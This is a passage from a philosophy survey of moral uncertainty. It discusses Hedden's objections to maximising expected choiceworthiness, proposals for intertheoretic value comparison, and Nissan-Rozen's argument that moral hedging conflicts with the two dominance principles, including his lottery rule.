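Here T₁, T₂ and so on are the moral theories a person takes seriously, and P(Tᵢ) is her credence in each. O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, P(Oⱼ | A) is the probability of an outcome if she does A, and Vᵢ(Oⱼ) is a number for how good that outcome is on theory Tᵢ. The part in square brackets is the act's expected value on a single theory. The outer sum combines these values across theories, as in the earlier calculation about eating meat, which had two theories and no uncertainty about outcomes.

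Hedden calls MITE "the only game in town". My Favourite Theory ignores the stakes, so it implies that someone who is 51% confident that an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous, should have the abortion. A rule of avoiding whatever is worst according to any theory ignores how likely each theory is. Hedden takes MITE's failure to cast doubt on every formal rule for moral uncertainty. That inference depends on rejecting the alternatives, but he says he has no space to argue further against My Favourite Theory.

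### Why theories share no unit

A theory of value typically ranks outcomes and gambles between them. If the ranking obeys certain axioms, we can represent it with numbers, so that the better gamble always has the higher expected value. But many sets of numbers will do, because if a value function V represents the ranking, so does aV + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zero points and degrees of different sizes.

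The choice of b doesn't affect MITE's advice, because it adds the same amount to every act, but the choice of a affects it greatly. Multiplying one theory's numbers by a thousand leaves its ranking of acts unchanged but makes the theory count for a thousand times as much in the sum.

Hedden's example, which goes back to Derek Parfit, is about someone who is sure that only happiness matters but unsure whether to rank worlds by total or by average happiness. She can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but average happiness will halve from its present level, x. On the total view, the change is worth

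24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion × x

On the average view it is worth −x/2. If p is her credence in the average view, MITE favours the larger population whenever (1 − p) × 6 billion × x is greater than p × x/2. The x cancels, so MITE favours the larger population unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

Hedden thinks this is crazy. We could multiply the average view's values by a large number, but we would have to decide how large. The total view will then outweigh the average view once the increase in population passes some point, and neither theory determines where that point should be.

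### Three attempts to find one

Ted Lockhart proposed that we treat all moral theories as having the same amount at stake in every choice. Each theory's best available act gets the same top score, and its worst gets the same bottom score. Hedden objects with the example of choosing whether to create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by about the effect of a hangnail. Lockhart's principle rules out in advance the possibility that this choice matters more on the total view than on the average view. Hedden doubts that such comparisons make sense, so he doesn't claim that it does matter more, but he sees no reason to assume that the stakes are equal.

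The principle also changes the scales from one choice to the next. Christian Tarsney points out in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that it can therefore lead someone knowingly into a course of action that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. Suppose she divides her credence equally among three theories and receives three offers. Each offer is a gain of 1 on two of the theories and a loss of 10 on the other, with the loss on a different theory each time. Lockhart's scaling counts the gain of 1 and the loss of 10 as equally important, so she accepts all three offers and ends up with 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 on each theory.

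Andrew Sepielli once suggested looking for points on which theories already agree. For worlds with one inhabitant, the total and average views agree that happiness of 10 is better than 4, that 4 is better than 2, and that the first gap is three times the second. So we could give these worlds the same numbers on both views and work out everything else from there. But the two views also agree about these ratios in worlds with two inhabitants. If we match the numbers for one-person worlds, a two-person world with happiness of 10 each scores 10 on the average view and 20 on the total view. If we match the two-person worlds instead, the one-person worlds no longer match.

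The choice of worlds has large effects on Hedden's population example:

| Size of the worlds used to match the scales | Credence in the average view needed to reject the larger population |
|---|---|
| One person | Above 99.9999999916% |
| 6 billion people (before the change) | Above 66.7% |
| 24 billion people (after the change) | Above 33.3% |

Matching the scales at the present population gives an answer that seems sensible, but so does matching them at the future population, and someone evenly divided between the theories would get opposite advice depending on which population was used. Sepielli himself gave up the proposal.

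Jacob Ross suggests working backwards from what it would be rational to do. Suppose someone is torn between traditional morality and Peter Singer's view of animals, and is choosing between veal and a vegetarian wrap. On Ross's account, saying that a hundred times as much is at stake on Singer's view as on traditional morality means, among other things, that she should order the wrap if her credence in Singer's view is above about 0.01. Hedden objects that this is circular if we want to use MITE to work out what she should order.

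Hedden allows that MITE could have a more modest use. Stefan Riedener proved that if our judgements about what uncertain people ought to do obey certain axioms, and each theory's ranking does too, we can choose value functions on which MITE agrees with all those judgements. MITE would then help us keep our judgements consistent, as ordinary decision theory does for our preferences. But we have plenty of preferences before we learn decision theory, whereas Hedden has few if any intuitions about what morally uncertain people ought to do, and he suspects most readers are the same.

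Riedener has defended a constructivist view on which comparisons between theories are just the result of ideal deliberation about what to do under moral uncertainty. If he is right, we can't object to the comparisons because they come from judgements about what to do. But the deliberation still needs intuitions to start from, so Hedden's complaint that we lack them remains.

But many people do have such intuitions. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a doctor, Susan, with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and splitting it equally would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it counts for nothing.

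| | Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | Charlotte's welfare counts fully | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All to Anne** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Split the vial** | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| **All to Charlotte** | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial seems the sensible thing to do, even though it is not the best act on either view. Hedden could reply that Susan ought to give the whole vial to Charlotte if chimpanzees count and to Anne if they don't. This reply is consistent, but few people will find it obvious.

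### Tarsney on theories that are close relatives

Susan's case also avoids the problem of units, because Anne's welfare is worth the same on both views Susan is considering. Tarsney builds his reply to sceptics such as Hedden on cases of this kind. His character Clara is sure that we should maximise good consequences and that pleasure is good, but doubts whether beauty is good in itself. Only pleasure counts on one of her two theories, while the other also counts beauty and includes an exchange rate between them. Clara can therefore measure beauty in units of pleasure. If her credence in the pleasure-only theory is 0.7, an option with 10 units of pleasure is worth 10, while one with 8 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty is worth 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 11.

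Tarsney uses the term "comparability class" for a group of theories with enough in common for such sums. He admits that sharing a value isn't always enough. Clara might believe that if only pleasure counts, its value is an objective fact, but that if beauty counts as well, morality depends only on what we happen to care about. She would then have no obvious reason to think a unit of pleasure matters equally on both theories. In other cases a rough comparison may be possible. Someone might be unsure whether the interests of badly off people count twice as much as other people's, and not know whether this would mean counting theirs for more or everybody else's for less. She can still set limits on the exchange rate, and that will often settle what she should do.

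Sceptics have to explain why the hard comparisons should stop Clara from making the easy one. As Tarsney points out, values can be hard to compare even when there is no moral uncertainty. A person may be certain that she has duties to her country and to a sick relative and still find no common measure for them, but nobody infers from this that she should stop weighing ordinary risks.

This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons are never possible, but it doesn't obviously help with Hedden's own example. The total and average views both value happiness, but an extra unit of it has a fixed value on the total view, while on the average view its value shrinks as the population grows. Tarsney also concedes that comparability classes may be "few, small, and far between". People torn between Kant and utilitarianism may have to guess which family of theories is right, and hedge only within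 it.

### Optional good deeds and absolute bans

Some theories don't fit MITE's formula even when we consider them alone. Many people believe that giving a large part of one's income to charity is admirable but optional. If we assign numbers according to how good the outcomes are, MITE would require someone certain of this view to give away as much as possible, even though the view doesn't require it.

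Suppose instead that we give donating and saving equal value because both are permissible. Then MITE implies that she should save if she has any credence at all in a mild form of egoism, on which saving is a little better. This holds even if she is almost certain that donating is more admirable.

Hedden also doubts that any numbers could represent such a view. Sending $1,000 to a charity online is better than posting it, since it arrives sooner at no extra cost. Whether the alternative to keeping the money is sending it online or posting it, both keeping and giving are permissible. If "neither is required" means "equal in value", then keeping the money is equal in value to sending it online and to posting it, so the two ways of giving must also be equal, which contradicts the fact that sending it online is better.

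Absolute bans cause a different problem. A moral view might hold that it is always wrong to risk murdering someone, even for a chance of saving someone else. If murder has a finite negative value and rescue a positive one, a small enough risk of murder will be worth taking. We could give murder a value of minus infinity, but then anyone with even the slightest credence in the ban would have to obey it. There are technical ways around this, but the choice between them affects MITE's advice, and Hedden says we have no good reason to choose one over another.

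Tarsney offers absolutists a way to hedge without MITE. In his example, David believes that an absolute ban applies whenever an act would more likely than not break it. He can save ten people by killing Thomas, who may be an innocent threat or a murderer, and he is unsure whether one may kill innocent threats. Suppose he is 70% sure that Thomas is innocent and has an independent credence of 0.6 in the stricter theory, which forbids killing innocent threats. The probability that he would break a genuine ban is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Because this is below 0.5, he may kill Thomas, even though the theory he thinks more likely forbids it. This shows that one can sometimes hedge even with a theory that doesn't fit MITE. But the method depends on David's rather unusual view of absolute bans, which the absolutist in Hedden's example would reject.

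Hedden concludes that each moral theory may fit some formal framework, but no one framework will fit them all. He adds that if a person may reasonably give some credence to a theory that doesn't fit, MITE gives her no advice. That is too quick. An investor may faintly suspect that her choice of shares involves values that nobody can weigh against each other, but Tarsney rightly says that she can still try to maximise her returns. Decision theorists need some way to stop tiny credences from ruining every calculation, whether or not those credences are moral.

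### Voting, ranges and other ways round

MacAskill and colleagues accept that MITE won't cover every case. They recommend something like it where theories share a unit, and methods borrowed from voting where they do not. One such method is the Borda rule. On each theory, an option gets one point for every option it beats, and those points are multiplied by the person's credence in the theory. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that ranks A above B and B above C, and 0.4 in one that ranks B above C and C above A. A scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so under this rule she should choose B.

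This method needs only rankings, and it gives some weight to how badly an option does on each theory. But if C were not available, A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. It is odd that C makes a difference, since it is worse than B on both theories. For theories that measure value but share no unit, MacAskill has proposed rescaling their values until all have the same variance, a measure of how widely values are spread.

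Rules that avoid comparisons have a further problem. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Johan Gustafsson argues that My Favourite Theory, which he had earlier defended, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series on every theory the person takes seriously. He extends the argument to the Borda rule and to equalising variance. The three offers above show how this can happen under the Borda rule, since two of the three theories favour each offer. This makes Hedden's challenge harder to avoid, but it is no objection to Hedden's own advice to follow the true theory.

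Jennifer Rose Carr tries to leave theories out of the calculation. On her proposal, as *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes it, a person assigns credences directly to claims about how much moral value an act really has, then takes the average. Ron Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that she still has to justify the comparisons. Someone who doubts whether a fish's suffering is as bad as a human's needs a reason to assign one value to eating fish rather than another. Aboodi thinks Carr's method is still usable, but it does not remove the problem that worries Hedden.

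*The Hard Problem* also considers theories that rank acts without specifying how much better one is than another, and suggests that few theories are like this. A credible theory has to imply that bombing a school is much worse than giving $4,999 to a malaria charity, and that giving $4,999 is only a little worse than giving $5,000. Where the information is incomplete, we can use a range of numbers, just as we would for the latitude of Chile. However, if a theory contains nothing but a ranking, this approach rules out little beyond options that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better, so it would leave many uncertain people free to do almost anything.

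Recent work on machine ethics has not settled the question either. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by priority, which removes the need for a shared unit but lets a small gain on a higher-ranked theory outweigh a disaster on a lower-ranked one. *Accounting for Context* (2026) allows comparisons between theories and lets credences vary with context. Its main result is that some rules of this kind will prefer an act that is worse on every theory.

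### Do we need a super-subjective ought?

Hedden questions whether we would need a rule for hedging even if we had a perfect one. He considers three reasons for having a subjective "ought" alongside the objective one, and doubts that they apply to moral uncertainty.

One is that people often cannot know the relevant facts. You had no way to tell that the bottle held poison. But Hedden finds it plausible that basic moral truths are a priori, or knowable by reflection, without any particular experience. If so, anyone could in principle work them out, however hard that may be.

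This probably doesn't help much. An engineer may have all the data she needs to work out whether a bridge is safe but no time to finish the calculation. The answer is within her reach in the same sense, yet she should still keep people off the bridge. Hedden could say that the engineer's doubt is about a descriptive matter, whether the bridge will fall, while Susan's is moral. But then that is the only difference between them, and the appeal to what people can know does not explain why it matters.

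Another reason for wanting a rule for hedging is that people need guidance. Hedden agrees that people should often think harder about morality, but he says ordinary reasons explain this. The true moral theory, whatever it is, will usually favour reflection if reflection leads people towards the truth and they act on what they find.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a case that is awkward for this explanation. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self saying what she will think about chimpanzees after long reflection. It seems she should pay. But it would be better to keep the $5 and give the whole vial to Charlotte if Charlotte's welfare counts, or to Anne if it doesn't. Hedden can say that the letter is worth buying because Susan might otherwise help the wrong patient. Yet on his view she ought simply to help the right one, and the letter is useful only because she can't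 tell which that is.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under quite general conditions, an agent who is unsure of her own values gains in expectation by refining them before she chooses. This supports Hedden's claim that we have reason to deliberate. But the proof treats uncertainty about values as relevant to what a rational agent should do, so it fits less well with his claim that only descriptive beliefs affect what we ought to do.

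Hedden thinks a good person wouldn't want guidance about hedging itself. Here he relies on Smith's charge of fetishism, though more cautiously than others have. He suspects that Harman overstates the charge, and he sees nothing wrong with someone who wonders what fairness or respect requires, or whose motives change along with her moral beliefs. He objects only to the motive behind hedging. Susan's case makes even this objection hard to accept, since she could split the vial out of concern for Anne and Charlotte, without thinking about rightness as such.

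The remaining reason concerns blame. Ignorance of the poison excuses you, and the subjective "ought" reflects this. Hedden has some sympathy with Harman's view that moral ignorance does not excuse, but he finds it less compelling when the stakes are small or the mistake is less glaring. For example, vegetarians don't usually feel much anger at friends who eat meat. But he notes that this could be because we are reluctant to blame people for things we can imagine doing ourselves, rather than because the friends have an excuse.

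Hedden doesn't need to settle whether moral ignorance excuses people. A brutal childhood may partly excuse a violent man, but nobody concludes that, in some special sense of "ought", he ought to have been violent. Moral ignorance could likewise excuse people without affecting what they ought to do. This makes Hedden's position safer than Harman's main argument, which fails if Max is blameless.

MacAskill and colleagues think there is a simpler reason to believe in a super-subjective ought. In their example, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally, so she would lose nothing by choosing the risotto. She thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but that they might. She seems to make some kind of mistake if she orders the foie gras, even if animals turn out not to matter.

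Hedden has a possible answer in a note about people who act against their moral beliefs. He says that such a person has either acted wrongly or held a belief she ought not to have held, because there is a sense in which one ought always to believe the true moral theory. On this view, if animals don't matter, Jane's mistake would be suspecting that they do. That is a harsh judgment of an ordinary doubt, and it fits poorly with his argument against MITE, where he assumes that if moral uncertainty is ever reasonable, people can reasonably give some credence to false theories.

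Hedden ends up close to Weatherson. He thinks that what we ought to do depends on the true moral theory and our descriptive beliefs, though he holds this view as a default, until somebody shows what purpose a super-subjective ought serves. They differ over how accessible the moral truth must be. Weatherson applies his externalism even to people whose evidence strongly supports a false moral theory. Hedden suggests that there may be no such people, because if moral truths are a priori, everyone's evidence already entails them.

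## Ittay Nissan-Rozen: hedging can conflict with rational choice

Hedden doubts that anyone can find the numbers a hedger needs to compare the stakes across moral theories. Ittay Nissan-Rozen supposes that we have the numbers, and describes a case in which a hedger who uses them must break one of two basic principles of rational choice. In *Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015), he suggests that hedging fails because these comparisons are meaningless.

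Many hedgers think that a rational and morally motivated person ought to maximise expected moral value. A weaker thesis is that the stakes according to each theory must play some role in her choice. Someone who thinks the worst possibilities should get more weight than MITE gives them, for example, could accept only the weaker thesis. Nissan-Rozen attacks the weaker thesis, so a hedger cannot answer him just by adjusting MITE's formula.

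His case depends on two attitudes to risk. A moral theory can include a view about gambling. On one such view, an even chance of doing some good is worth less than half as much as doing it for certain. The person choosing also has an attitude to moral risk, the risk that the theory she acts on is false. If she is neutral about moral risk, a credence of 0.5 that an act has a value of 1 counts for 0.5. She can be neutral about moral risk and still give some credence to a theory on which gambling is bad.

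### The donor and the coin

A donor can give her money to charity C or toss a fair coin to decide between charities A and B. She divides her credence equally between two theories, T1 and T2, and is neutral about moral risk. On T1, a gamble that helps A with probability p and otherwise helps B is worth p², so the coin toss is worth only 0.5² = 0.25. T2 is neutral about risk.

| | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | Donor's average |
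|---|---|---|---|
| **Charity A** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Charity B** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Charity C** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| **Coin toss between A and B** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 or 0.5, depending on the method |

C is better than the toss on both theories. It seems obvious that a person should prefer an option that is better than the alternative on every theory she takes seriously. This principle, called dominance over theories, implies that the donor should give to C.

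But suppose someone has already tossed the coin, and the donor learns that it fell in favour of A. She prefers A to C, by 0.5 to 0.45. If she learns that it fell in favour of B, she prefers B to C by the same margin. It seems equally obvious that if a person would prefer one option's result to another's however the facts turn out, she should prefer that option before she knows the facts. By this principle, called dominance over states, the donor should choose the toss.

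She cannot obey both. If she chooses C, she knows that as soon as she sees the coin, she will wish she had chosen the toss, whichever way it fell. If she chooses the toss, she is certain it is the worse option, although she doesn't know which theory makes it worse.

The conflict arises across a range of numbers, whenever C is worth more than 0.25 on T1 and more than 0.5 on T2, and the two values add up to less than 1.

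The donor might try to avoid the conflict by becoming as averse to moral risk as T1 is to ordinary risk. An even chance that A is worth 1 would then be worth only 0.25 to her. Since C is worth at least 0.3 on either theory, she would prefer C to A and to B, and the conflict would disappear. But the opposite conflict would arise if C were worth 0.24 on T1 and 0.49 on T2. The toss would then be better than C on both theories, but she would still prefer C to A and to B. Her attitude to risk cannot match those of both theories if they disagree about risk.

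### Three ways out

A hedger could say that disagreements like this one never arise, because every genuine moral theory is neutral about risk. Hedden's introduction of MITE makes this reply more plausible, since he took the numbers from a theory's own ranking of gambles. On T1, C is about as good as a 0.55 chance of A, since 0.55² is about 0.3. If we give C a value of 0.55, T1 becomes neutral about risk and the toss is worth 0.5 on it. The donor's average for C rises to about 0.57, so she prefers C to A, B and the toss.

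The economist John Harsanyi thought that numbers of this kind measure value properly. Amartya Sen objected that they are only one of infinitely many ways to represent the same ranking. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) side with Sen and add that very few people could be certain Harsanyi was right. That uncertainty is enough for the donor's problem to remain, because someone might well suspect both that A does more than three times as much good as C and that it is wrong to gamble with charity. A rule for uncertain people should give her guidance even if her suspicion is mistaken.

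Another way out is to give up one of the two dominance principles, which few people will want to do.

Nissan-Rozen instead denies that we can compare the stakes on T1 with those on T2. The donor prefers A to C only because she treats a value of 1 on T1 as equal to a value of 1 on T2. Multiplying T2's numbers by 1.2 would raise her average for C to 0.51 and leave her average for A at 0.5. If nothing determines the right multiplier, it isn't settled that she should prefer A once she has seen the coin. Dominance over states then no longer requires her to choose the toss, and she can give to C without breaking either principle.

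### Are the comparisons to blame?

Dietrich and Jabarian don't discuss the donor, but their paper helps test this conclusion. They point out that "expected value" has several meanings when a person is unsure about both facts and values.

The standard method is to ask how good the whole gamble is on each theory and then average the answers. The toss scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 and giving to C scores 0.45, so the donor should give to C.

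On the ex-post method, we first imagine that all the uncertainty is resolved, which gives four equally likely combinations of a charity and a true theory. The toss is worth 1 if it helps A and T1 is true, or if it helps B and T2 is true, and 0 otherwise. Its average value is 0.5, so the donor should choose it.

The ex-post hedger compares stakes across theories as much as any other hedger, but she never violates dominance over states. So a hedger can make these comparisons and still satisfy dominance over states if she is willing to give up dominance over theories.

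However, the ex-post method has a serious drawback. It ignores T1's attitude to risk, because it uses T1's values for outcomes but not its values for gambles. Even someone certain that T1 is true would have to choose the toss, because its average would be 0.5 and C's only 0.3. The method can therefore make people ignore part of a theory they are sure of, although hedgers want people to take account even of theories they doubt.

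Dietrich and Jabarian also describe an ex-ante method, which treats the donor's moral uncertainty as part of the gamble. They compare it with the other methods using two risk-averse theories, each with a credence of 0.5. One option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The other option is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both theories and an outcome worth 0 on both. The toss is worth 1 on each theory. With either option, the person has an even chance of ending up with 4 or 0.

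| Method | Option with only moral risk | Option with only factual risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 2 | 1 |
| **Ex-post** | 2 | 2 |
| **Ex-ante** | 1 | 1 |

The standard method penalises factual risk but ignores moral risk, which is odd when every theory the person takes seriously is risk-averse. The ex-ante method treats the two alike. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the methods agree if and only if the person is certain that value is risk-neutral. They leave open which method she should use otherwise.

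They note that the same choice of methods arises in debates about equality between people. Suppose we replace T1 in Nissan-Rozen's case with a cautious person and T2 with one who is neutral about risk. Each prefers C to the toss, yet the toss will produce more total benefit than C however the coin lands. We would not normally infer from this that comparing one person's benefit with another's is meaningless.

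The comparison can also be easy in a moral case. Suppose T1 and T2 differ about whose welfare counts, as in the example of Susan and the chimpanzee, and about whether gambling with welfare is acceptable. A unit of welfare could then be worth the same on both theories, and the donor's problem would be just as bad.

The two principles can conflict even when nobody compares stakes across theories. Suppose, in a variant of Tarsney's example of the three offers, that the woman can only do nothing or enter a draw for one of them, with equal chances. She finds the three theories equally likely, and all are neutral about risk. Each offer is a gain of 1 on two theories and a loss of 10 on the third, so the draw is worth (1 + 1 − 10)/3, or about −2.7, on every theory. By dominance over theories, she should do nothing. But suppose she prefers whichever option is more likely to be better and ignores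 how much better it is. Whichever offer she draws, she will then think it two-thirds likely to be better than doing nothing, so by dominance over states she should enter the draw.

So giving up comparisons between theories does not guarantee that the two principles will agree. Nissan-Rozen's case is a real problem for the usual rules of hedging, but it doesn't show that the comparisons cause the problem.

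### What he would put in its place

Nissan-Rozen does not deny that people's moral credences should affect what they do. *Reasoning with Comparative Moral Judgements*, another of his papers, defends the view that moral judgements are beliefs and that these beliefs come in degrees. His argument against hedging also leaves My Favourite Theory standing. If the donor were slightly more confident in T1 than in T2, she would follow T1 and give to C. She would want to switch to A if the coin favoured A, but she would keep C if it favoured B, so she would break neither principle. (Gustafsson's objection, that the rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory, still applies.)

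Nissan-Rozen has also proposed a rule that one should not choose an act if one thinks it more likely than not that some other available act is morally better. In his 2012 article *Doing the best one can*, he argues that when people cannot give their options exact moral values without being arbitrary, sometimes the only rational thing for them to do is hold a lottery. He develops the idea at length in his doctoral thesis, *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)* (2011).

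One of his examples is about a single kidney and ten patients. Call the three leading candidates Ira, Jo and Kay. The person deciding ranks them differently on different grounds:

| Age | Chance of success | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Ira | Kay | Jo |
| Jo | Ira | Kay |
| Kay | Jo | Ira |
| The other seven | The other seven | The other seven |

Suppose she thinks each ranking is equally likely to be correct. She then thinks it two-thirds likely that Ira should get the kidney rather than Jo, two-thirds likely that Jo should get it rather than Kay, and two-thirds likely that Kay should get it rather than Ira. Whichever she chooses, she will think it more likely than not that she should have chosen somebody else. If she gives Ira, Jo and Kay equal chances in a lottery, no other option is more likely than not to be better. Nissan-Rozen uses a result from game theory to prove that there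 is always a lottery with this property.

The other seven patients get no chance, because the person deciding is sure that all three leading candidates should come before them. John Broome defends lotteries because he thinks everyone who needs a kidney has a claim to it, so if he thought a lottery was right here, he would have to include all ten. Nissan-Rozen finds that implausible, because the person deciding can tell each of the seven that she is sure someone else should have the kidney.

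Circular preferences of this kind are hard to avoid under his rule. He proves that if A is better than B and B is better than C, the rule is certain to rank gambles consistently only if the credence that A is better than C equals the sum of the other two credences minus a half. Someone certain of the first two comparisons would need a credence of 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 in the third, which is impossible. He describes this result as a failure of his search for a complete moral theory that people could follow rationally.

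The thesis also let people maximise expected moral value whenever they could compare the stakes. By 2015 he thought that they never could, so they would have to rely on the rest of the rule or on something like it. That part allows Susan to split the medicine, but it also allows her to give the whole vial to either patient. It does worse in the case of the draw, which the woman must enter even though entering is worse than doing nothing on every theory she takes seriously. This is because the rule compares the results of two gambles state by state to work out how likely one is to be better than the other, and by that method the draw is two-thirds likely to be better than doing nothing.

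Nissan-Rozen's rule and Weatherson's view often lead to the same choice. Under the rule, someone who is 80% sure that eating meat is better than abstaining may eat it, however terrible that would be if she were wrong. But if she were 80% sure that abstaining is better, the rule would require her to abstain. Weatherson thinks what she should do depends on whether eating meat is actually wrong. The difference is greater with Harman's Max. Because he has no moral doubts, My Favourite Theory, Nissan-Rozen's rule and MITE all imply that he should kill the shopkeeper.
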